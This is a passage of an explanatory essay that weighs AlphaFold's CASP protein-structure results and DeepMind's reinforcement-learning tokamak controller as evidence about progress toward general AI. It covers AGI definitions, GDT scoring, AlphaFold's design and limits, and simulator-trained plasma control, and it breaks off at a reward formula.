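# What AI successes in protein structure prediction and nuclear process control show about the path to general intelligence

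## What success at one task is taken to show about general intelligence

AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported a program that controls the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds a fusion plasma in place with magnetic fields. Both programs are excellent at their own task, but neither can do the other's, because AlphaFold has no input for magnetic measurements and the controller has none for protein sequences.

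Some people see programs like these as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive ability. Others see them as proof that a machine can be superb at one task and no closer to being able to do anything else. Part of the disagreement is about facts concerning the programs, but much of it comes from people using "general", "the AI" and "evidence" in different senses.

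### Narrow and general

A narrow AI system is built and trained for one task or a small family of tasks. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gives a practical sign of narrowness, which is that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after a small change in context or specification before it works again.

General intelligence, in the broadest usage, is the ability to learn and perform the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still disagree about how to define general intelligence precisely, and the choice of definition affects what a program like AlphaFold can show about it.

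One approach is to test machines as psychologists test people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and give each domain a tenth of the score. GPT-4 and GPT-5, both since replaced by newer models, scored 27% and 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, stresses that parity has to hold across the whole profile of abilities, so exceptional ability in one domain cannot make up for a gap in another.

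OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to reach a given level of skill over a given range of tasks.

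AlphaFold does not qualify as AGI on any of these definitions, but they differ in how much a better AlphaFold would count. On the psychometric definition it would count for essentially nothing, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how. On OpenAI's definition it would add to a list of jobs that machines do better than people. On Chollet's, accurate predictions would not show intelligence unless someone also reported how much knowledge and data went into producing them.

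Other researchers reject general intelligence as a goal. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are not general either. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, loses to an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, because a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They may well be right that "general" is the wrong word for human intelligence. But a machine that matched the human range would be just as remarkable under another name, and we would still need to ask whether AlphaFold is a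 step toward it.

### Scoring performance and generality separately

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, offers the most useful way to separate performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The paper compares nine earlier definitions of AGI, all of which include generality to some degree, though some set no standard of performance.

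| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | crowd work by people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
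| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The general column reflects the chatbots of 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced. A rating in that column is the level a system at least reaches on most tasks, so a few superhuman skills do not raise it. To count as Competent AGI, for example, a system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones.

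AlphaFold therefore sits at the top of the narrow column, beside the chess engine Stockfish. The scheme lets a person call AlphaFold superhuman without implying that it is nearly general. However, it doesn't explain how a system could move from one column to the other. The rows rank skill, and nothing in the table places a Level 5 narrow system closer to Competent AGI than a Level 1 narrow system. The chatbots in the general column were not developed from Stockfish or AlphaFold.

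Morris and colleagues' scale has two weaknesses that matter for the protein case. First, it uses percentiles of human performance, which fit badly here because people hardly ever work out protein structures unaided. Biologists mostly determine them by experiment, so "better than all people" is a lower bar than it sounds, and laboratory accuracy is a more demanding comparison. Second, Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass. They call their own placements approximate and offer no benchmark. Burnell and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same people, have since proposed ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and would compare a system on each with a sample of adults who finished secondary school. They argue that a system with a serious weakness in even one of the ten would probably fail at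 some real-world tasks that most people manage.

### The model, the method and the team

Could the AI that predicts protein structures also control a plasma? The answer depends on what "the AI" refers to.

It may refer to the trained model, meaning the network with its weights fixed, in which case the answer is no. AlphaFold predicts protein structures from sequences and cannot do anything with a tokamak, however the request is worded.

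DeepMind used partly the same method to produce AlphaFold and its plasma controller. It trained neural networks for both, adjusting their internal numbers little by little to improve a score. But AlphaFold learned from an archive of structures that laboratories had already measured, while the plasma controller learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. How much else the two methods have in common is an empirical question.

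Or it may refer to the people who chose the problem, gathered the data, designed the network and decided what counted as success. Then the answer is clearly yes, since one company did both. This reading changes the verdict from narrow to general, even though the facts about both programs are the same.

Much of Chollet's argument concerns this confusion of skill at a task with general intelligence. When an engineer solves a test problem and writes the solution down as a program, he says, the intelligence is the engineer's, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. He grants that a program that learns may be intelligent, but points out that training data can do the same job as hand-written knowledge. With enough examples, designers can "buy" skill on a task without making the system any better at unfamiliar ones. He therefore distinguishes generalisation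 to cases that the system has not met before from generalisation to cases that neither it nor its developers had met or prepared for. Predicting the structure of a new protein is a clear example of the first kind but much weaker evidence of the second, because the developers knew exactly what kind of problem the system would face.

Developers make many decisions in building an ordinary trained system. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) lists the type of network, its depth and width, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the weights in the loss function and the rule for stopping, among others, and estimates that an applied project rarely involves fewer than fifty such decisions. The monograph is self-published and a weaker source than the others, and its estimate is rough, but the list itself is hard to dispute. Kriuk adds that large general-purpose models still depend on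 people to choose prompts, fine-tuning settings and material to retrieve.

Even "the trained model" can be defined to include more than the model itself. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and users never encounter them separately. By that rule, a language model with access to AlphaFold is a system that can predict protein structures. If it also has access to the plasma controller, it can do both tasks from the opening paragraph. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

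### Three claims that one success can pull apart

Someone who says that AlphaFold "shows we are on the path to AGI" may be making any of several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

The continuum claim is that success at one task is a step along a scale that ends in general intelligence. Critics call this the first-step fallacy. Goertzel reports that many recent enthusiasts for deep neural networks expect step-by-step improvement of current systems to lead to human-level AI. His own "core AGI hypothesis" holds instead that building systems with broad scope and strong generalisation is a different kind of undertaking from building narrow ones. Chollet regards general intelligence as a matter of degree but still rejects the continuum claim, because he holds that skill at a task is independent of how general a system's intelligence is. People with general abilities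 can learn chess, he writes, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

The transfer claim is that the methods behind a narrow success, rather than the trained model itself, will work on many other tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, that specialisation wins, and cite AlphaFold as the archetype because its designers got their gains from training and architecture fitted to a single scientific problem. They support this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm beats all others across every possible problem, and with evidence that tasks sharing one network can interfere with each other.

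The theorem supports their argument less than they suggest. As Chollet notes, it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and the real world does not present that mix. They also concede that one system might match the specialist if it developed specialised internal parts. And they accept the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that approaches which scale with computing power tend to beat those that rely on domain knowledge. They even expect designers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to predict their structures. So their argument, if it succeeds, counts against one trained model doing everything, but it does little to weaken the claim that methods transfer.

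The gradual-progress claim is that AI capability advances in steady, predictable increments rather than sudden jumps. It resembles the continuum claim but is independent of it, since progress along a continuous scale can still come in leaps. Morris and colleagues, who arrange AGI as a series of levels, allow that movement between levels may be uneven and that a system able to learn new skills could speed it up. Refusing to name a date for AGI does not imply gradual progress either. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". He was talking about whether people would agree on when AGI had arrived, and they could disagree about that even if progress came in large jumps.

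The same score can support different claims, depending on how it was reached. CASP is a blind test, held every two years, in which groups predict protein structures that have been measured but not yet published. Suppose that CASP scores rise slowly for years, and then one team improves sharply after borrowing a type of network that others had developed for translating text. The sudden improvement is evidence against the gradual-progress claim, and the borrowing is evidence for the transfer claim. Neither has much bearing on the continuum claim. Now suppose that the same final score had come from many small improvements, all of them rules about proteins that chemists wrote by hand. That would support the gradual-progress claim and weaken the transfer claim, even though the predictions would be exactly as accurate.

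### What makes a success evidence

To say that an observation is evidence for a claim is to say that it should raise one's confidence in the claim, and Bayes's rule states by how much. In its odds form, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With H for the hypothesis and E for the observation:

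P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

A likelihood ratio above one supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below one counts against it. A ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the observation. So even if the continuum claim would explain AlphaFold's success, the success supports the claim only if it would have been less likely were the claim false.

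Chollet's point about chess can be put in terms of the likelihood ratio. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well has almost certainly used a general ability to learn and would have been unlikely to get there without one, which makes the ratio high. A program can reach the same standard through hand-written knowledge, fast search or an enormous number of training games, whether or not it could learn anything else, so its ratio is close to one. Playing chess well is therefore much stronger evidence of general ability in a person than in a program, which may be why intuitions that people formed by judging each other mislead them about programs.

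The ratio also depends on how fully one describes the observation. A program's accurate prediction of protein structures would support the transfer claim far more strongly if the program had little built-in knowledge of proteins.

AlphaFold and the plasma controller both came from DeepMind, so their successes may not be independent evidence. The controller's success has to be weighed given that AlphaFold had already succeeded, and it adds little if DeepMind's skill at picking suitable problems explains both. Laboratories also publish the problems they solve and say less about those they tried and dropped. One would therefore expect a list of published successes whether a method works on nearly everything or only on a few well-chosen problems.

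## Blind tests of protein structure prediction

Protein structure prediction largely avoids selective reporting, because people outside the AI laboratories choose the test cases and score the answers. They do this in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which began in 1994. AlphaFold's reputation rests mainly on its CASP results.

### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which cells use twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its chain folds around a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the iron binds the oxygen.

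A prediction program takes a protein's sequence, written as a string of letters, and returns the positions of the protein's atoms in space. It predicts only the finished shape, not how the chain folds into it. Laboratories can measure the shape instead, but this can take months or years for a single protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes AlphaFold 2, reports that structures had been measured for around 100,000 unique proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

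Before deep learning, some researchers tried to predict a protein's structure from its sequence by simulating the physical forces between atoms. That takes too much computation even for proteins of moderate size, and small errors in the physics make the prediction inaccurate. Others looked for evolutionarily related proteins of known structure, which usually have similar shapes. AlphaFold 2 belongs mostly to this evolutionary tradition, though its designers also built in some geometry and physics.

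### How CASP keeps the test blind

In each CASP round, laboratories that are about to finish measuring a protein's structure give its sequence to the organisers, who pass it to the competing groups. The groups send back predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measurement. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes the test as double blind, because the predictors do not know the structures and the assessors do not know whose prediction they are scoring. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round (CASP16), reports 110 research groups from 22 countries and over 128,000 submissions.

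Before CASP, researchers usually tested their programs on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this risks biasing predictions toward the known answer, even when researchers are careful. Neural networks increase the risk because the test structure may have been in their training data. To guard against both problems, CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the part they judge, and CASP's call for targets asks laboratories to withhold papers, preprints, database entries and conference material until predictions have been submitted.

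A program that could only reproduce stored structures would be unlikely to match an unpublished one closely, so a close match is strong evidence of real predictive skill. The evidence is weaker when the protein has a published relative with nearly the same shape, because a program could score well by copying the relative.

### How to compute GDT

The score that people quote most often from CASP is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. A scoring program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds how far each residue is from its true position. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

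GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions.

Take an invented protein of ten residues, with errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 6 and 11 Å. Four residues are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å:

GDT = (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5

If the last residue were 50 Å out instead of 11 Å, the score would still be 67.5. Another common measure, the root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error, so it is much more sensitive to a single bad residue. In this example it would rise from 4.3 Å to 16 Å. Jumper and colleagues deal with this by computing the deviation over the best-fitting 95% of residues.

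A GDT of 90 is hard to reach. Even if a prediction places every residue within 2 Å of its experimental position, at least 60% of them must be within 1 Å.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in CASP13 in 2018. For the next round it built what Jumper and colleagues call a completely different model.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences that resemble the target's. It arranges them in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row for each related protein and one column for each position in the chain. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one of the charges would weaken the fold, so relatives with that mutation often have a compensating change at the other position. Columns 12 and 80 then vary together, which suggests that the two residues are close in space even though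 they are far apart along the chain. The program can also use measured structures of related proteins, called templates.

It keeps a second table, the pair representation, with a row and a column for every residue. The cell at row 12 and column 80 holds a list of numbers describing how residues 12 and 80 relate. For a protein of 100 residues with 500 aligned sequences, the alignment has 50,000 cells and the pair table has 10,000.

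Both tables then go through the Evoformer, a stack of 48 network blocks that refine them together. In each block, the network multiplies the contents of each pair of columns in the alignment, adds up the results over all the sequences and uses the total to update the matching cell of the pair table. This gives the pair table information about which columns vary together. The pair table in turn influences which parts of the alignment the network combines.

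The Evoformer also updates the pair table using triangles of residues. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 10 Å apart. A pair table that broke this rule could not describe a real object. The network therefore updates each cell using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. It still has to learn the distances, but this design makes consistent ones easier to learn.

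The structure module converts the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, starting with all of them at the same point and facing the same way. It then moves and turns them in steps. At this stage the network can ignore the bonds that hold the chain together, so it can adjust every part at once. A penalty late in training makes improper bonds less likely, and a conventional physics program called Amber corrects those that remain. This last step does not raise the GDT score.

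AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back through the same network, a process its designers call recycling. Jumper and colleagues tracked the predicted structure through the network for two CASP14 targets. For the protein LmrP, the right structure appeared early. For Orf8, the network changed the structure several times and needed nearly its full depth to reach the final one.

The program also predicts its own accuracy for each residue, as a score from 0 to 100. Across 10,795 protein chains, these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. Biologists rely heavily on such scores because most predictions will never have a measured structure to be checked against. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that a collaboration including Google DeepMind and NVIDIA added almost two million "high-confidence" protein complexes to the public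 AlphaFold database.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. Training compared the predicted and true atom positions many times, each time lining up the two structures on a different residue, so the network had to place each atom correctly relative to its surroundings. DeepMind also hid or altered some entries in the sequence alignment and trained the network to restore them, as developers do with words when they train language models.

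These steps already gave high accuracy, and DeepMind raised it further by self-distillation. A trained network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences with no measured structure. DeepMind kept the predictions with high confidence scores and trained a new network from scratch on a mix of these and the PDB data. To stop the new network from repeating the old one's answers, DeepMind gave it cropped proteins and alignments with fewer sequences.

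### The result in 2020

CASP14 ran from May to July 2020. DeepMind announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones, which had no useful template. When the organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, took the best prediction from any group for each target, the median for 2020 was also above 90.

AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16 Å) over 87 domains, the sections of protein that the assessors score separately. The next best of the 146 entries had a median error of 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0 Å). With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. CASP ranks groups by adding up how much better each group did than the others on each target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a later review, gives the totals as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group.

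Eighty-seven domains is a modest sample, so Jumper and colleagues also tested the program on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had deposited after its training data cut-off. They excluded chains with a close template in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å, somewhat higher than at CASP, but these were whole chains, in which a small mistake about how two domains fit together moves many residues. This test was not blind, since the structures were public by then, but its results make it unlikely that CASP's organisers had happened to pick proteins that suited AlphaFold.

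### The record since then

DeepMind's rivals soon adopted AlphaFold 2. At CASP15 in 2022, no group stood out, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), and most of the best groups used the program in some way. Many of them worked on finding more related sequences for the alignment. The large gain that year was in predicting complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute that gain directly to AlphaFold methods.

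In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. It keeps the pair table but relies less on the alignment. A diffusion network replaces the structure module. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the randomness to produce a structure. Because the network places individual atoms instead of whole residues, the same procedure works for every kind of molecule.

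DeepMind at first kept AlphaFold 3's trained weights confidential and now provides them to scientists only for certain non-commercial uses. Other groups have built open versions. According to Understanding AI, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University co-founded one such project, OpenFold, in 2021, and drug companies help fund it because they do not want to depend on Google. OpenFold releases its source code and training data along with its models. Tamarind Bio's *Structure Prediction*, a vendor's list of tools, describes two other models, Boltz-2 and Chai-1, as reproductions of AlphaFold 3. Such projects help outsiders find out which parts of a result depend on the published method and which on DeepMind's data or computing power.

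CASP16 tested AlphaFold 3 and many programs built around it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the results differed widely from one kind of problem to another.

| What groups had to predict | Size of the test | Result | Comparison with experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 54 scored units | median of best GDT scores above 90 | about as close as measurement allows, for most |
| Protein complexes | 40 targets | about 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains | probably still short |
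| Antibody and nanobody complexes | 8 targets | poor on 3 | short, with some successes |
| RNA structures | 42 targets | almost all poor without a template | far short |
| Positions of drug-like molecules | 228 complexes in four sets | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å | adequate in roughly half of cases |
| Proteins and other molecules with several distinct shapes | 10 targets | 5 partial successes | accurate for one previously unknown shape |

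The best scores on single proteins hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, despite the arrival of AlphaFold 3. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions are now as close to the measured structures as measurement error permits. For three targets, comparing the predictions with the experimental structure led an assessor to suggest corrections to the structure. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the correct fold for every target. AlphaFold 3 improved on AlphaFold 2 mainly by avoiding bad failures. The two had the same median GDT, but AlphaFold 2 scored more than ten points lower on seven targets.

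When scores stay flat at the top of the scale, it is hard to tell whether the programs are still improving, so CASP sought harder problems for its 2026 round. In its call for targets, it gave laboratories a rule of thumb about AlphaFold 3: "If it struggles, we want it." Readers therefore can't simply compare average scores from CASP17 with those of earlier rounds, because a drop might reflect only the harder targets.

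In the first news from CASP17, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of the candidate structures. The information came from the supercomputer center itself, and the article gives only rankings, without accuracy scores that would show how close the predictions came to the measured structures.

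DeepTech's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) reports that DeepMind disbanded the original AlphaFold team on 29 July 2026, after moving most of the paper's authors to other projects, including the Gemini language models, genomics and nuclear fusion. The article treats this as a sign that AI for proteins has stalled, but the move would make equal sense if DeepMind regarded the original problem as solved.

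Several companies claim to have surpassed AlphaFold 3 on problems where it is weak, but no blind test supports their claims. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published a report on IsoDDE, its private drug-design system, claiming more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a benchmark of unfamiliar pairs of proteins and small molecules. Isomorphic ran the comparison itself. DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ* reports that another company, Geodesic Intelligence, claims a 79% success rate on antibody complexes for its NovaAtom-Lite, against 47% for AlphaFold 3. Both claims may be true, but the developers chose the benchmarks and knew the answers were public, which CASP's founders set out to avoid.

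### Where predictions fail

AlphaFold 2 needs an alignment of related protein sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences, while sequences beyond about 100 added little. In CASP16, alignment depth made only a minor difference, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that very few targets in that round had shallow alignments. Target size mattered more. Of the 21 scored units on which even the best group fell below a GDT of 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

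Evolutionary evidence is scarcest where an antibody binds its target. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years tend to change together, and an alignment of their sequences can reveal this. But an antibody arises within one animal's immune system, often in response to something the animal's ancestors never met, so it has no shared evolutionary history with its target. The most successful group in CASP16 partly got around this by generating many candidate structures and combining AlphaFold with an older, physics-based program for fitting molecules together.

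Proteins that change shape are another weak point. AlphaFold usually outputs a single structure, but many proteins switch between several, and some stretches of chain have no settled shape. On the ten CASP16 targets with several distinct shapes, all five partial successes had at least a partial template. In another challenge, groups predicted the shapes of a flexible six-residue link between two parts of a bacterial protein. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with an estimate of how often the link takes each one. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory data.

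There is less blind evidence on mutations, for which CASP has no category. A method that depends on alignments should have trouble with them, because changing one residue in a chain of 300 leaves the list of related proteins almost unchanged. The program therefore receives nearly the same input even if the mutation would wreck the real protein. Yet in one impressive but isolated case, in CASP15, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would cause two copies of a protein to swap parts, an arrangement that nobody had seen before.

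For drug design, the most important question is how a ligand, a small molecule that binds to a protein, sits in the protein's pocket. AlphaFold 3 predicted this better in CASP16 than any competing group and far better than a popular traditional program. Researchers usually count an error of up to 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider 1 Å more realistic for a chemist deciding which compound to make next. AlphaFold 3 met that stricter standard about half the time. The test was also fairly easy, because the molecules came from drug companies' work on well-known proteins and the PDB already held similar complexes. The organisers cite a separate benchmark in which the accuracy of such programs fell dramatically on complexes unlike any in the PDB.

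When groups had to rank molecules by how strongly they bind, the best result was a Kendall's τ of 0.42. This statistic is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, about 71% of the pairs were therefore in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings got no better in a second round, when the organisers provided the measured structures. The difficulty therefore lay in estimating binding strength, even with the correct structure.

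The failure on RNA is the most informative about whether the method transfers. Like a protein, an RNA molecule is a chain that can fold into a shape, and groups have tried hard to adapt AlphaFold's approach to it. In CASP16, the best deep-learning entries were still no better than traditional ones. They usually got the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks right and the unusual ones wrong. For one target, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs found in the laboratory.

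Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. If they are right, the method transfers to a new problem only where people have already collected a large archive of answers. A result in IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which relays a report in *Nature*, is consistent with this. A group of drug companies trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures, and it did much better than models trained on public data.

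### Physics or family resemblance

People who study these programs disagree about what the programs have learned from the PDB. The networks may have learned some approximate physics, namely which arrangements of atoms are stable. Or they may be very good at recognising which known proteins a new one resembles and adapting the known shapes. The answer bears on how far the skill extends, because a network that had learned physical rules should also work on molecules unlike those in its training data.

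The best evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned physics is that it is often accurate when no similar structure is known. Jumper and colleagues report that its accuracy extends to folds that were new to the archive, which copying the shape of a related protein cannot explain. In one CASP14 target, AlphaFold 2 also correctly placed the side chains around a zinc atom, although the program does not represent zinc.

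AlphaFold 2's ability to judge structures supports the same view. For CASP16, a group called MassiveFold produced about 8,040 candidate structures for each of many targets, and other groups had to pick out the best. On 24 single proteins where the choice made a real difference, AlphaFold 2's confidence scores did better than the leading independent methods. The top-scoring structure was typically only about 0.02 less accurate than the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Physical energy calculations are used to tell stable structures from unstable ones, so a network that does this well has learned something with a similar use. However, AlphaFold had produced the candidates, and it may be better at judging its own output than other structures.

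The failures support the view that AlphaFold relies on resemblance to known structures more than on physics. Accuracy drops when a protein has few known relatives, when an interface has no evolutionary history, and when a ligand is unlike those in the archive, even though the same physics applies in each case. The success of hybrid methods is also some evidence against the physics view, because if AlphaFold already contained good physics, an old docking program probably would not help it with antibodies. The organisers caution that they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the docking program and how much from the large number of candidates.

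For proteins that change shape, Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe a controversy over whether the programs succeed only when all the relevant shapes were already in the training data. Because the PDB contains so many similar structures, even CASP's assessors found it hard to tell whether the best predictions had drawn on one of them.

A hypothesis from Jumper and colleagues would explain much of this. They suggested that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but relies on it much less to refine that shape. If so, what the network has learned about local geometry would hold for most proteins, while the overall arrangement would still depend on evolutionary evidence. This seems to fit the record better than either extreme. It would also mean that what AlphaFold has learned about physics is real but patchy, and most reliable for the kinds of molecule most common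 in the archive.

### New proteins and new tasks

CASP's results show that AlphaFold and its successors can predict protein structures that were absent from their training data and unknown to their developers. Under Chollet's distinction, this is skill at new cases of a familiar task, because every group knows months in advance which kinds of molecule to expect.

The developers can also rebuild their programs between rounds, as DeepMind did between 2018 and 2020, so an improvement from one CASP to the next includes whatever they learned in the meantime. CASP has no category that tests how well a program itself adapts. Such a test would require freezing the program, giving it an unfamiliar kind of problem and recording how much new data it needed.

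A group's prediction in CASP also has no effect on the protein's measured structure, and a bad prediction doesn't make the next one worse. In a tokamak, by contrast, each command to the magnets changes the plasma that the controller has to deal with a fraction of a millisecond later.

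## Experiments with learned control of fusion plasmas and fission reactors

A program that learns to control a plasma in a simulator may come to rely on features of the simulator that the real machine doesn't share. Much of the research on learned plasma control is about that risk, and several groups have now tested such controllers on real tokamaks. Research on learned control of fission reactors is less advanced.

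### What a tokamak controller has to do

TCV, the research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center, has a vessel 1.5 metres high and about half a metre wide. A single run, called a shot or a discharge, lasts one to two seconds. During a shot, the controller has to keep the plasma's electric current, position and shape close to their targets by changing the voltages on 19 magnetic coils.

A plasma's shape affects how well it holds its heat and where the escaping heat lands. A tall, narrow plasma holds heat better than a round one, but it is unstable, so a slight drift up or down tends to grow. In the tallest plasma that DeepMind's controller held, an uncorrected drift would have grown nearly threefold in 0.7 milliseconds. When control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. Physicists call this a disruption, and it can damage the machine.

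During a shot, sensors around the vessel measure magnetic fields, and the control system has to infer the plasma's shape from those readings because no instrument measures it directly.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's controller, describe how engineers usually solve this problem. Before the shot, they calculate the coil currents that ought to produce the desired shape. During the shot, separate feedback loops correct the vertical position, the radial position and the plasma current. Each is a PID controller, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms in its formula:

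u(t) = Kp e(t) + Ki ∫ e(t) dt + Kd de(t)/dt

Here e is the gap between the target and the measured value, u is the correction, and engineers choose the three constants. The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so the correction keeps growing until even a small persistent error is gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps sudden swings. Most tokamaks add an outer loop that estimates the plasma's shape in real time and adjusts the coil currents accordingly.

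These controllers usually work well, but they are laborious to design. Engineers have to stop the loops from interfering with each other and redo much of the design whenever physicists want a different plasma shape.

### Training a controller in a simulator

Degrave and colleagues replaced all these loops with a single neural network. It takes in 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets, and outputs a voltage command for each of the 19 coils 10,000 times a second. They trained a network for each experiment by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation.

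The simulator, FGE, treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits. It calculates the plasma's shape by requiring the magnetic force on the plasma to balance the plasma's pressure (J × B = ∇p). It describes heat and current in the plasma with simple curves that have a few adjustable numbers, instead of calculating how they spread. With this simplification, the simulator needs little enough compute to be used for training and is accurate enough for shape control.

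Because nobody knows those parameters exactly before a shot, the designers drew new values for each simulated run, within ranges taken from past TCV experiments. The network did not receive these values as input, so it had to find commands that worked across the whole range. The designers also added the delays and noise of TCV's real sensors and power supplies to the simulation.

The designers then had to express what they wanted as a reward. For each goal, such as the right current or the right outline, they converted the error into a mark between 0 and 1. They combined the marks with a formula that gives most weight to the worst one. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, give one version of it:

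r = Σ wᵢ xᵢ exp(α xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(α xᵢ)

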